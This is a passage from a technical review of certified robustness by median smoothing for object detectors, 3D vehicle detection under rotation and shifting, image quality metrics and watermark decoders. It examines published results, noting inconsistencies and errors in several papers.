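| Budget ε | Certified precision | Certified recall | Correct detections with a certificate | Possible boxes per box reported without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.30% | 16.07% | – | 1.0 |
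| 0.10 | 63.13% | 13.46% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 41.39% | 10.79% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 0.36 | 28.86% | 9.10% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 15.82% | 6.78% | 42% | 2.4 |

Precision falls much faster than recall because the number of boxes that an attack could add grows with the attack budget. With 2,000 runs and a budget of 0.10, the certificate must allow for an attack filling any slot that holds a box in about 30% or more of the runs. This threshold drops to 5% at a budget of 0.36 and 1% at 0.50. At 0.50, a false box that appears in 20 of the 2,000 noisy runs therefore counts against the detector as much as one that appears in every run.

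The paper by Chiang and colleagues is inconsistent about how many images it used. According to the main text, the experiments used all 5,000 images in the test set. According to the appendix, the budget experiment used only the first 500, the same images as the main experiments. The NeurIPS reviews show that the submitted version used only 500 images and that one reviewer would vote for acceptance only if the final version covered the full set. Chiang and colleagues probably reran the main experiments and didn't update the appendix.

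For the same settings at ε = 0.36, certified recall is 9.10% in the budget experiment but 11.44% in the detailed results behind the main table, so the budget table is best read as a trend measured on 500 images. A reviewer pointed out that, with so few images, the sampling error was larger than the differences between sorting methods. Using ten times as many images cuts that error to about a third, but the gap between 3.97% and 4.18% is still too small to settle which sorting method is better.

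### How large a budget of 0.36 is

A budget of 0.36 spread evenly over all 519,168 values in a 416 × 416 pixel colour image changes each value by 0.13 of a brightness level. The paper does not state the input size, but 416 × 416 is common for YOLOv3. The change would be 0.17 at 320 × 320 and 0.09 at 608 × 608.

An image file with whole-number brightness levels cannot store a change that small. An attacker could instead change about 8,400 of the values, or 1.6% of them, by one level each. The attacker could also spread the change over a 20 × 20 block of pixels, at between two and three levels per value, or change a single pixel by 53 levels in each colour. A person would be unlikely to notice any of these changes except perhaps the last.

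Lébé and colleagues attacked standard, unprotected detectors with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, nearly three times the certified radius of 0.36. On KITTI, a collection of road scenes, an attack called DAG reduced mean AP from 78.7% to 37.3%. On aerial images of runways, an attack on the box coordinates reduced it from 96.5% to 2.2%. A certificate at 0.36 therefore covers a relevant kind of change, but not the full budget used in these attacks.

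### Whether the bound is loose

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the attack that cut the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, used 20 steps and five noisy samples per gradient. This made it too weak to show that the bound is loose. Lébé and colleagues ran DAG for 100 steps, enough to ensure it used its full budget.

The experiment also measured only recall, although the certificate's guarantee is weaker for precision. At a threshold of 0.8, the certificate allows recall to fall from 20.9% to 11.4% and precision to fall from 91.9% to 29.7%. DAG interferes with the detector's classification stage. An attack designed to add false boxes would have tested the guarantee on precision. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for an attack tailored to the defence and for the success rate of a strong attack on object detectors. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much of the 1.1% is due to the smoothing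 and how much is due to a poor attack.

The way the certificate works gives better reasons to think the bound is loose. An object that moves to another slot loses its certificate even if the detector still reports it, so the certified recall is lower than it needs to be. Certified precision assumes that a single attack can fill every unstable slot in an image and remove every detection that lacks a certificate, all at once, but filling different slots may well require different changes to the image. The true AP under attack is therefore likely to be well above 4%, but the DAG experiment does not show how far above.

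### Patches and stickers

Many physical attacks on detectors use a patch, such as a printed sticker or a pattern on clothing, that can change a small part of the picture by any amount. The ℓ2 budget of 0.36 does not cover these attacks. A 50 × 50 patch that changes every value by half the brightness range produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 43, about 120 times the budget.

Certified defences against patches therefore assume a limit on the area that the attacker controls, not on the length of the change. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first to prove robustness against patches that hide objects from a detector. It adapts image classifiers already robust to patches, and on three datasets, including COCO, its accuracy on clean images was close to that of the best detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) instead makes copies of the image with different parts masked,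 so that at least some copies hide the whole patch and an ordinary detector can find the object in them. A separate procedure checks whether this works for a given object against every attack within the assumed limits.

ObjectSeeker's masking can be applied without knowing the patch's shape, size or position. However, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), its guarantee requires explicit constraints on the number and size of the patches. In that paper's tests with one to three patches, the best defences without guarantees, PAD and NutNet, kept AP above 80% and outperformed the certified ones. ObjectSeeker's performance fell relatively little as the number of patches rose.

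Patch certificates and median smoothing guard against different attacks, so their scores are not comparable. A patch defence gives no guarantee against a faint change spread over the whole picture. Chiang and colleagues suggest extending median smoothing to patch attacks as future work.

### Certified detection in 2026

Other researchers have tried to verify detectors without smoothing. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues start with a range for each pixel value and work out, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network can take. This yields an interval for every box coordinate, and the 16-corner rule turns the intervals into a worst-case IoU. The guarantee applies to the original network, requires no noisy runs and has no sampling error.

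Using the exact rule for bounding IoU, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified 75.0% of the boxes on runway images against changes of up to 0.0006 per pixel value. They certified only 2.8% when they bounded each arithmetic step of the IoU formula separately. For changes of up to 0.0008, the exact rule certified 27.8% and the step-by-step method certified none.

These perturbations are small even by the standards of median smoothing. On a 256 × 256 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.0008 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.355, so a smoothing budget of 0.36 would cover all such changes and many others. But direct verification can also handle particular kinds of change with a much larger ℓ2 length. When the whole runway image became brighter or darker by up to 0.004 (about one brightness level), which is an ℓ2 length of up to 1.8, 94.4% of the boxes were still certifiable.

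Scale is the main obstacle to verification. The runway network had only three convolutional layers and output a single box, so its verification did not involve matching or non-maximum suppression. For a full YOLO network with 640 × 640 images, Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic propagation of ranges may need more than 5,000 GB of memory.

A detection task in the annual competition for verification tools gives a sense of what the field now treats as a challenge. The task, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), uses a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core. Its images are 52 × 52 pixels, a sixty-fourth of the area of a 416 × 416 image. Tools must prove that at least one of the unfiltered candidate boxes still detects the object.

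Liu and colleagues avoid the memory problem by sampling, and they verify full-size YOLO models on COCO, but only against random perturbations. They tested eight models, randomly changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 in the case of YOLO11x. For that model, their method verified 94.9% of the detections that survived a million random perturbations. At 640 × 640, such a perturbation typically has an ℓ2 length of about 2.5, seven times the budget of Chiang and colleagues. This does not make the guarantee stronger, because a random change rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

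*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 to quantify how reliably their boxes locate the runway during aircraft landing, at a risk level the user chooses. The method does not certify the boxes against attacks.

Lébé and colleagues instead limit how strongly most of a detector's layers can amplify a change in the input. One such detector, LipFCOS, kept a mean AP of 72.8% on KITTI under the DAG attack, which reduced the standard version to 37.3%. It runs once per image, and its AP on clean images fell by only 4 points, to 74.7%. However, it has no certificate, and the final layer that predicts the boxes is unconstrained.

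Their July 2026 survey of certified detection covers median smoothing and direct verification, including a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified in 2025 on crops of 128 × 128 pixels. According to the survey, the verification methods do not yet apply to large detectors and datasets, and smoothing is hard to use where speed is critical because it takes 2,000 runs per image. The survey cites no later method that certifies a full-size detector on COCO against ℓ2 attacks, so the certified AP of about 4.2% from 2020 still appears to be the best result.

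## Three-dimensional vehicle boxes under rotation and shifting

A driving system must also handle changes that can far exceed an ℓ2 budget of 0.36, such as the car ahead turning by a few degrees. *COMMIT*, a method by Huang, Chu and colleagues, extends median smoothing to such changes. The attacker can turn the vehicle ahead to any angle or place it at any distance within a given range, but cannot alter pixels freely.

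The method works for camera detectors, LiDAR detectors and fusion systems, which combine data from both sensors. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a list of the three-dimensional positions where the pulses hit something.

The certificate covers only the vehicle directly in front and uses the highest-scoring vehicle box from each noisy run, which avoids matching boxes between runs. The results on COCO suggest that extending it to several objects is not straightforward, although Huang and colleagues say it is and point to the sorting and binning used by Chiang and colleagues.

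### Separate noise for camera and LiDAR

Pixel brightness and laser coordinates have different units, so there is no reason to give them the same amount of noise. COMMIT adds noise of level σ_x to the image and σ_p to the point cloud. Suppose the attack changes the image by an ℓ2 length of M_x and the point cloud by M_p. The percentile theorem requires a single noise level, so the proof first multiplies the point coordinates by σ_x/σ_p. The noise then has level σ_x everywhere, and the change to the point cloud has length M_pσ_x/σ_p. Combining the two lengths by Pythagoras and dividing by σ_x gives

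√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²),

which takes the place of ε/σ in the shifted percentiles.

With both noise levels at 0.25, an image change of 0.20 contributes 0.8 and a point-cloud change of 0.15 contributes 0.6. The combined shift is 1.0, so the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles. Doubling σ_p alone reduces the shift to 0.85 and narrows the range to about the 20th to 80th percentiles, but it also gives the detector noisier point clouds. The experiments used equal levels for both sensors, 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifting, so they don't show whether unequal noise helps.

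The formula compares two point clouds coordinate by coordinate, so they must have the same number of points in a matching order. Real scans may not meet these requirements, because a vehicle reflects different laser pulses as it turns.

### A grid over angles and distances

The change from −30° to +30° is too large to certify in one step. COMMIT therefore divides the range into 600 intervals of 0.1°, or a range of distances from 10 to 15 metres into 500 intervals of one centimetre. For each interval, it compares the inputs at the two ends to find M_x and M_p. It then runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the input at the left end and reads off the order statistics for the shifted percentiles. For any angle z in the whole range,

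minᵢ Qᵢ(p₋) ≤ smoothed output at z ≤ maxᵢ Qᵢ(p₊),

where Qᵢ is the percentile function at the i-th grid point. The method needs only the transformed images and point clouds, not a formula for how a turning car changes them. Earlier smoothing methods for such transformations did need one.

The printed theorem defines M_x and M_p using the nearest grid point for each sensor separately, so the two definitions could use different points. The algorithm avoids this problem by measuring both changes from the same end of the interval.

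A more serious condition in *COMMIT* is the partition assumption. It requires that, within a small enough interval, no two inputs are further apart than the inputs at its two ends. Otherwise, M_x or M_p could be too small, and the certificate would not cover every angle in between. For example, a laser pulse might hit a wing mirror only in the middle of an interval, changing the point cloud there but not at either end.

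Huang and colleagues write that the assumption is hard to prove, so they checked it empirically. They took random pairs of images from six locations and found that the distance between the endpoints bounded the distances between the pairs. They plotted only image distances, so the check gives no evidence about point clouds. According to their description, it also used rotation intervals of 0.06°, shorter than the 0.1° intervals in the certificates. The guarantee therefore depends on an unproven assumption that the ℓ2 certificate for photographs does not need.

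The grid also affects the statistics, because the bounds must hold in all intervals at once. For 95% confidence over the whole range, each of the 600 intervals can have at most a 1 in 12,000 chance of failing. With 1,000 runs, the largest combined shift that still gives a finite bound is then about 2.35. At σ_x = 0.25, this means the image can change by at most 0.59 within an interval, even if the point cloud does not change.

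The printed pseudocode does this calculation incorrectly. It divides a number by the count of intervals, as would make sense for a failure probability, but then uses the result as a confidence level in the binomial search. If followed literally, the pseudocode puts each bound on the wrong side of the percentile it should cover. It also does not account for the 14 bounds of a box, two for each of its seven parameters. Correcting that omission would lower the largest shift only from 2.35 to 2.26.

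Certifying rotation takes 600,000 model runs per scene. Certifying rotation and distance together on the same grid would take 300 million, so the approach suits transformations with one or two parameters.

### From seven intervals to a volume overlap

A three-dimensional box has seven parameters: three for its centre, three for its width, height and length, and one for its rotation about the vertical axis. Median smoothing gives an interval for each. The 16-corner rule for flat boxes doesn't apply here, because the predicted box may be rotated relative to the true one.

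COMMIT instead bounds the intersection and the union separately. For a given centre and angle, a larger box has both a larger intersection with the true box and a larger union with it. The smallest possible dimensions therefore give a lower limit on the intersection, and the largest give an upper limit on the union:

IoU ≥ I / (V + V_max − J).

V is the volume of the true box, and V_max is the volume of a predicted box with the largest dimensions. I and J are lower limits on how much the smallest and largest predicted boxes, respectively, overlap the true box.

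Both boxes stand upright, so each overlap is a height multiplied by an area on the ground. If the boxes have heights h and h′ and their centres differ in height by d, they share a height of min{h, h′, (h + h′)/2 − d}, or zero if that is negative. The method uses the largest d that the intervals allow.

For the ground area, COMMIT draws an envelope around every position and angle that the predicted footprint could take. Each corner of the footprint can lie anywhere in a small rectangle, and the envelope is the smallest convex shape that contains all four rectangles. No predicted footprint can have more area outside the true footprint than the envelope does. Subtracting the envelope's area outside the true footprint from the predicted footprint's area therefore gives a lower limit on the overlap.

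This bound is valid but can be quite loose. For a car 4 metres long whose predicted position is uncertain only along its length, by ±0.5 metres, the worst real IoU is 0.78. The formula gives 0.60 because its envelope extends half a metre beyond the car at both ends, while a predicted box of the right length can stick out at only one end at a time. The formula can certify an IoU of 0.5 up to an uncertainty of ±0.67 metres, although the real IoU stays above 0.5 up to ±1.33 metres.

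Angles need extra care because they wrap around. If a vehicle faces 0°, some noisy runs may return 1° and others 359°, and the interval then covers nearly the whole circle. To avoid this, an implementation has to put the point where the scale wraps far from the expected angles.

### The CARLA experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 62 scenes for each transformation. The scenes came from 15 locations in one town, with a blue, red or black car in front, and with or without buildings and pedestrians. Camera images were only 64 × 87 pixels. The base models were trained on images and point clouds with added noise, and all of them detected and located the vehicle correctly in every scene before any attack.

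*COMMIT* tests rotations of ±30° because, according to the paper, a car changing lanes usually turns less than that. The shifting test covers distances of 10 to 15 metres because the tested detectors begin to fail in that range. All of them were accurate at less than 10 metres and much worse by 15.

A scene passes the detection test if the vehicle's confidence score stays above 0.8, and it passes the box test if the volume IoU stays above 0.5. The paper labels the box results AP, but they are shares of scenes, not average precision. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of scenes that the smoothed detector passed under attack, and the second is the certified share.

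| Detector (sensors) | Detection, ±30° | Box, ±30° | Detection, 10–15 m | Box, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 80.65% / 75.81% | 3.23% / 0% | 27.42% / 27.42% | 1.61% / 0% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% / 0% | 54.84% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 80.65% / 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50.00% / 50.00% | 98.39% / 53.23% | 83.87% / 61.29% | 80.65% / 48.39% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 8.06% / 0% |
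| MVX-Net (both) | – | – | 95.16% / 85.48% | 100% / 0% |

The table omits MVX-Net's rotation results because they can't be right. At ±30°, the published certified detection rate is 99.71%, which is higher than the 93.55% measured under attack, and no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.71%. The paper's supplement, *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material*, lists the same figures under a noise level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Its row for 0.25 is also impossible, with a certified rate of 50.00% and a rate under attack of 3.23%.

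The two headline figures for rotation, 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified IoU, come from different detectors, but a driving system needs both from the same one. FocalsConv has certified detection in all 62 scenes but certified IoU in none. CLOCs has certified detection in 31 scenes and certified IoU in 33, so it has both in at least 2 scenes and at most 31.

*COMMIT* concludes that fusion systems are more robust than single-sensor detectors. The results for CLOCs, a fusion system, support this for boxes at ±30° rotation and for shifting, but the camera-only MonoCon has a higher certified detection rate than CLOCs under rotation. At ±20°, the LiDAR-only SECOND has certified boxes in 100% of scenes and CLOCs in 69.35%, but SECOND drops to 0% at ±25°. The 100% figure is doubtful, because a separate table gives SECOND 0% at ±20° for 15 of the same scenes.

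The thresholds also affect the ranking. At ±30°, SECOND's share of certified detections is zero at a score threshold of 0.8, 62.90% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.2. For boxes, every detector's certified share under rotation falls to zero once the required IoU reaches about 0.6.

Smoothing does not always improve a detector under attack. Without smoothing, CLOCs detected the vehicle in every scene for rotations up to ±20°, while the smoothed version detected it in only half. At ±30°, the unsmoothed detector's rate fell to 3.23%, while the smoothed one's stayed at 50%. Increasing the noise to σ = 0.5 raised CLOCs' certified detection rate for ±30° to 79.03% but cut MonoCon's from 75.81% to 30.65%.

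### Where the certificate is tight

These experiments test the bound's tightness much better than the attack on the COCO detector did. The attacker controls only one number, so Huang and colleagues could try 6,000 angles in steps of 0.01° or 5,000 distances in steps of one millimetre. A search this fine is likely to come close to the true worst case.

The detection certificates are tight under rotation. The certified and attacked rates are equal for CLOCs and FocalsConv at ±30°, and they differ by three scenes for MonoCon. SECOND's rates are also equal, but only because both are zero. The certificates are less consistently tight under shifting. For distances from 10 to 12 metres, FocalsConv passed 96.77% of scenes under attack but was certified on only 4.84%.

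The box certificate is much looser. CLOCs kept an IoU above 0.5 in 61 of the 62 scenes at ±30°, but only 33 have a certificate. At ±10°, FocalsConv passed every scene under attack but has no certificates.

A finer grid would probably not close this gap. In 15 of the scenes, Huang and colleagues also divided each range into 600 intervals regardless of its width. This made the steps for ±10° three times smaller but did not change the certified shares. The remaining causes are the spread of the box parameters under noise and the IoU formula, which in the example above allowed only half the true uncertainty. A sharper formula could therefore raise the certified shares without changing the detectors or the noise.

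All these certificates apply to particular simulated scenes. A car on the road meets new scenes for which nobody has computed a grid. Huang and colleagues describe certification as a check before deployment, after which the smoothed detector needs about 100 noisy runs per prediction. The *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material* lists the lack of tests on real vehicles as a limitation and describes them as ongoing work.

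### Later work on certified sensor fusion

*MMCert* (2024) also certifies models with several kinds of input, but against a different attack. It treats each input as a collection of basic elements, such as pixels or three-dimensional points, and lets the attacker add, delete or modify a limited number in each collection. The defence runs the model on random subsets of the elements and combines the predictions. It therefore covers added and deleted points in a point cloud, which COMMIT's distance formula cannot represent. But a turning car changes too many pixels at once for this kind of limit to be of much use.

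Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify models that take both text and images, and prove that separate certificates for the two inputs do not in general give a joint one. COMMIT's formula illustrates the same problem with two sensors. If a detection is certified for any combined shift up to 0.9, an image change of 0.8 and a point-cloud change of 0.6 are each harmless alone, but the formula combines them into a shift of 1.0, which the certificate does not cover.

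The square-root formula solves this problem for two Gaussian noises. Text needs a different calculation because words change in discrete steps, and Delattre and colleagues derive one that handles both kinds of noise at once. They tested it on filters for harmful text-image combinations and on tables of mixed data, but not on driving. COMMIT adds noise directly to the pixels and point coordinates, although they incorrectly describe it as adding noise in a shared internal representation.

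Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception*, list using fewer noisy runs and more types of sensor data as goals for future work. No later method appears to have certified three-dimensional boxes from combined camera and LiDAR data, so CLOCs' 53.23% at ±30° remains the result to improve on. That figure depends on the partition assumption and is subject to the doubts about the pseudocode.

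## Single scores: image quality and watermark detection

When a model returns a single number, the percentile bound applies directly, with no slots or matching. Examples include networks that score image quality and programs that check an image for a hidden watermark.

### Why someone would attack a quality score

A no-reference quality metric is a network that takes one picture and returns a score meant to match human ratings. Streaming services use these metrics for quality control, and public benchmarks use them to rank image-processing software. A developer can therefore rise in a ranking by adding a faint pattern that raises the score without improving the picture. According to *Guardians of Image Quality*, attackers can manipulate search-engine rankings in the same way.

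The same thing can happen without ill intent. Developers often train image-processing software to maximise a quality metric, and the software can learn to add visible artefacts that the metric rewards.

### A denoiser trained for quality scores

*Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) applies median smoothing to image quality metrics. Its method, DMS-IQA (Denoised Median Smoothing for Image Quality Assessment), puts a denoiser in front of the metric, as Chiang and colleagues did for detection. Denoising is harder here because grain and blur are part of what quality metrics measure. Any noise the denoiser leaves behind makes a good picture score badly, while removing too much may let a bad picture score well.

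The denoiser is a small network of seven layers, and its training combines three penalties:

- The squared-error loss penalises differences between the denoised picture and the clean original.
- The ranking loss penalises pairs of pictures that the metric puts in the opposite order from the human raters.
- The target loss penalises differences between the metric's score for the denoised picture and its score for the clean original.

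Each metric and noise level has its own denoiser, and the metric stays unchanged. Larger denoisers, including diffusion models, were 10 to 100 times slower and gave almost the same correlation with human ratings.

The experiments tested five metrics on three collections of rated photographs (KonIQ, CLIVE and SPAQ), with 2,000 noisy runs per picture. The weak setting used σ = 0.12 and ε = 0.06, and the strong setting used σ = 0.18 and ε = 0.36. The table shows results for the strong setting, averaged over the five metrics. The first number in each pair is how much smoothing changes the metric's rank correlation with human ratings, where a correlation of 1 means the metric ranks the pictures in the same order as the raters. The second is the width of the certified interval as a share of the metric's range. Lower is better for both.

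| Method | KonIQ | CLIVE | SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing alone | 0.38 / 5.3% | 0.43 / 5.5% | 0.25 / 4.9% |
| With a denoiser trained only on squared error | 0.14 / 6.8% | 0.06 / 8.3% | 0.04 / 7.6% |
| DMS-IQA | 0.09 / 4.3% | 0.04 / 7.1% | 0.02 / 6.3% |

DMS-IQA preserves the original metric's ranking of pictures much better than plain median smoothing does, but its interval is narrower than plain smoothing's only on KonIQ. Plain smoothing's narrow intervals partly reflect its poor accuracy, since smoothing reduces the variance of the metric's scores, as Shumitskaya and colleagues note. The comparison would be fairer if the width were divided by the spread of smoothed scores across pictures instead of by the metric's full range.

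The extra penalties do not help on every measure. On SPAQ, the simpler denoiser preserved Pearson correlation better than DMS-IQA in both settings.

The certificate is tight enough to rule out a real attack. On 100 KonIQ pictures, an attack with a budget of 0.36 raised the unprotected metrics' scores by an average of 5.0% of their range. The DMS-IQA certificate limits the increase to 2.1% on average, and the measured increase was 0.14%. The measured increase is weak evidence of how loose the bound is, because the attack targeted the unprotected metric, not the smoothed one. A benchmark still could not rely on the certificate to separate two programs whose scores differ by less than about 2%.

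Shumitskaya and colleagues also give about 3.3σ as the largest budget for 2,000 runs, but this figure ignores sampling error. At that budget, even the highest of the 2,000 scores has a 37% chance of lying below the true upper bound. Their experiments use budgets of at most 2σ, where the order statistics can give valid bounds.

Another test used a metric to guide the removal of noise from 100 pictures. The remaining error was 0.173 with the unprotected metric, 0.176 with plain median smoothing and 0.159 with DMS-IQA, so smoothing helped only with a good denoiser. Denoisers trained on one of three collections transferred poorly to a fourth, KADID, where rank correlation fell by 0.07 to 0.13. Training on all three reduced the drop to 0.04. The main drawback is speed, since scoring a 512 × 384 picture took about 300 times as long as with the unprotected metric.

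### Adding noise to features instead of pixels

*FS-IQA* adds noise to a picture's features instead of to the picture itself. It splits the metric into a backbone, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a small scorer, which turns the features into a quality score. An added module reduces the features to 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The backbone runs only once, on the clean picture. The method then adds 2,000 different samples of Gaussian noise to the features, runs the scorer on each noisy version, and takes the median score.

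The percentile theorem bounds the median score under any change to the features up to a chosen length. *FS-IQA* sets that length equal to the feature noise level σ_f, so the bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles. An attacker changes pixels, however, so the method also has to work out how large a pixel change can move the features that far. It does this with the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. The largest singular value of J, written ‖J‖₂, is the greatest factor by which a very small pixel change can grow on its way to the features. The certified pixel budget is then

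ε_x = σ_f / ‖J‖₂.

With σ_f = 0.5 and ‖J‖₂ = 5, for example, the budget is 0.1.

This last step is an approximation, so the result is not a certificate in the sense used so far. The Jacobian measures the network's sensitivity at the original picture, but the sensitivity may be higher a short distance away. Suppose a picture has one pixel, t = 0.1, the only feature is t², and σ_f = 0.1. The slope is 0.2, so the formula gives a budget of 0.5. But moving t from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the feature by 0.35, which is 3.5 times the permitted amount. A strict guarantee would need an upper bound on ‖J‖₂ over every picture within the budget.

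The formula is least reliable where the slope is close to zero, because the budget then becomes very large. *FS-IQA* does not certify pictures with ‖J‖₂ below 0.001, which made up 1.5% of the total.

The gains in accuracy and speed are large. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings on KonIQ, averaged over three no-reference metrics, and the time per picture.

| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time with certificate | Time without |
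|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing alone | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| DMS-IQA | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s | 0.033 s |

The columns do not show equal levels of protection, because σ is the noise added to features for FS-IQA and to pixels for the other two methods. A feature noise of 0.5 may correspond to a much smaller pixel budget than a pixel noise of 0.5. FS-IQA also trains its scorer directly on human ratings, while plain median smoothing leaves the metric unchanged, so some of the improvement may come from the training.

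Without a certificate, FS-IQA is over 200 times faster than DMS-IQA. Part of that gap comes from using 2,000 runs for each uncertified DMS-IQA prediction, when 100 might be enough. With a certificate, FS-IQA takes longer than plain median smoothing. Computing the Jacobian must take nearly all of its 6.9 seconds, since everything else takes 33 milliseconds.

The same experiments compared the median with the average of the noisy scores, and the correlations were identical to two decimal places. Quality metrics rarely return extreme values under noise, so the median's advantage here is its certificate rather than better accuracy.

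### Bitwise accuracy and the detection threshold

Companies that offer image generators can watermark the generated pictures with a hidden string of bits. An encoder network embeds the string by changing the picture slightly, and a decoder network reads it back. Bitwise accuracy is the share of decoded bits that match the true string. A detector reports a watermark if this share reaches a threshold τ.

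*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses 30 bits and τ = 0.83, so at least 25 bits have to match. A picture without the watermark matches about 15 by chance. If the company chooses its string at random, the chance of 25 or more matches is about 1.6 in 10,000, which is above the paper's upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

In a removal attack, an attacker tries to push the accuracy of a marked picture below τ, so a certificate against removal needs a lower bound on the accuracy. In a forgery attack, the attacker tries to raise the accuracy of an unmarked picture to τ or above, so the certificate needs an upper bound. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, including the true string. They smooth only the decoder, because detection doesn't use the encoder.

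### Three ways to smooth a decoder

The noisy runs produce many decoded strings, and Jiang and colleagues compare three ways of combining them.

The first is a separate vote on each bit. If a bit has its majority value in a share p of the runs, no attack shorter than the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) can change that majority value. The certified accuracy is the share of bits that are correct and have a radius at least as large as the attack budget.

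The second, multi-label smoothing, treats the positions of the 1s as a set of labels. In each run, the decoder picks the positions most likely to hold a 1, and the smoothed decoder keeps those picked most often. An existing theorem guarantees that at least a certain number of the true 1s remain in the set under attack. Since the set has a fixed size, a false 1 replaces each lost 1, making two bits wrong. With 15 true 1s, guaranteeing 12 therefore guarantees only 24 correct bits, one short of the threshold.

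The third computes the bitwise accuracy of each run and takes the median. The percentile theorem then bounds the accuracy directly, without certifying individual bits.

The median gave the lowest certified error rates for both removal and forgery. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the bits, which a vote on each bit ignores. As a test of that explanation, the table gives the largest budget at which 25 of 30 bits are certain to match under each of four invented patterns of error, ignoring sampling error.

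| Errors under noise | Vote on each bit | Median of bitwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One of six blocks of five bits is wrong in every run | 0.97σ | No limit |
| Each bit is wrong in 10% of runs, independently | 1.28σ | 1.45σ |
| All bits are wrong together in 10% of runs | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| Each bit is wrong in 25% of runs, independently | 0.67σ | None |

In the first pattern, the noise garbles one random block in each run, so each bit is correct in five runs out of six. Beyond a budget of 0.97σ, the vote on any one bit could flip. The first scheme certifies each bit separately, so it must then allow for all 30 votes flipping at once. But every run has exactly 25 correct bits, so the median count cannot move. The errors are correlated, since two blocks never fail together, and only the median scheme uses this correlation.

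The other patterns show that correlation is only part of the explanation. The median also does better when errors are rare and independent, because a run can contain up to five errors and still pass. If all errors occur in the same runs, the two schemes perform equally well.

Voting works better than the median when errors are frequent but scattered. If each bit is wrong in a quarter of the runs, the majority vote is still correct for every bit, but a typical run has only 23 correct bits, so the median misses the watermark even without an attack. The median needs a decoder that usually detects the watermark under noise, which helps explain why training mattered so much in the experiments. When Jiang and colleagues added noise during training, the certified rate of missed watermarks fell sharply, and the watermark's visibility barely changed.

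### What the watermark certificate covers

Jiang and colleagues tested images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E with σ = 0.1, 10,000 noisy runs and 99.9% confidence. They plot the certified error rates for budgets from 0 to 0.4 but give no table of values. The test settings determine how reliable the decoder must be at each budget.

| Budget ε | Most runs, out of 10,000, that may miss the watermark |
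|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,470 |
| 0.2 | about 180 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | no certificate possible |

Above a budget of about 0.32, even a perfect decoder gets no certificate with these settings, so the certified detection rate is zero. More noise would extend the range, but in the experiments very low and very high noise levels both gave worse certificates.

The printed formulas contain two mistakes. They sort the accuracies from highest to lowest, which would swap the lower and upper bounds. They also repeat the off-by-one error in the binomial formula of Chiang and colleagues, and that error matters more here. Because of it, the highest observed accuracy always counts as a valid upper bound, even at a budget of 0.4, where it has only a 27% chance of being high enough. If the published curves follow the printed formulas, they understate the risk of forgery at the largest budgets.

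The attacks in the same paper far exceed these budgets. Attackers who could only query the detector needed changes with an ℓ2 length of about 7 to 13. Attacks with full access to the decoder used lengths up to 2, and neither the smoothed nor the original decoder missed many watermarks at small lengths. Smoothing did help against larger changes that the certificate does not cover. Under the heaviest JPEG compression, the original decoder missed 25% of the watermarks and the smoothed one missed almost none.

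*Spread them Apart* (2025) needs no noisy runs. It ties each bit to a secret pair of pixels, and the bit survives as long as every pixel value changes by less than half the difference between the two. Sorting these half-differences shows how large a change an attacker needs to erase any given number of bits. The limit applies to the largest change in any single value rather than the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so the two guarantees are hard to compare.

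### Smoothing the final number

When a decision depends on a single number that the model usually gets right under noise, it is better to take the median of that number than to bound its parts separately and combine the bounds. Combining separate bounds assumes that every part can fail at once, which makes the result looser. The same thing happened with vehicle boxes, where COMMIT bounded seven parameters separately and then computed the worst overlap.

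For watermarks, one can also smooth the yes-or-no detection result. The median accuracy reaches τ when more than half of the runs detect the watermark, so a majority vote on detection gives the same certificate. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the decoder and its threshold as one classifier in this way, and certifies it against changes to pixel positions as well as pixel values. Keeping the median accuracy instead lets an operator change τ later without running the decoder again.

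Some tasks have no such final number. *MARCO* (2026), a watermark for computer-generated protein structures, votes on each bit because its guarantee is about recovering the message. Taking the median of bitwise accuracy would not provide this guarantee, since computing bitwise accuracy requires already knowing the correct message.

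## Predicted paths of pedestrians

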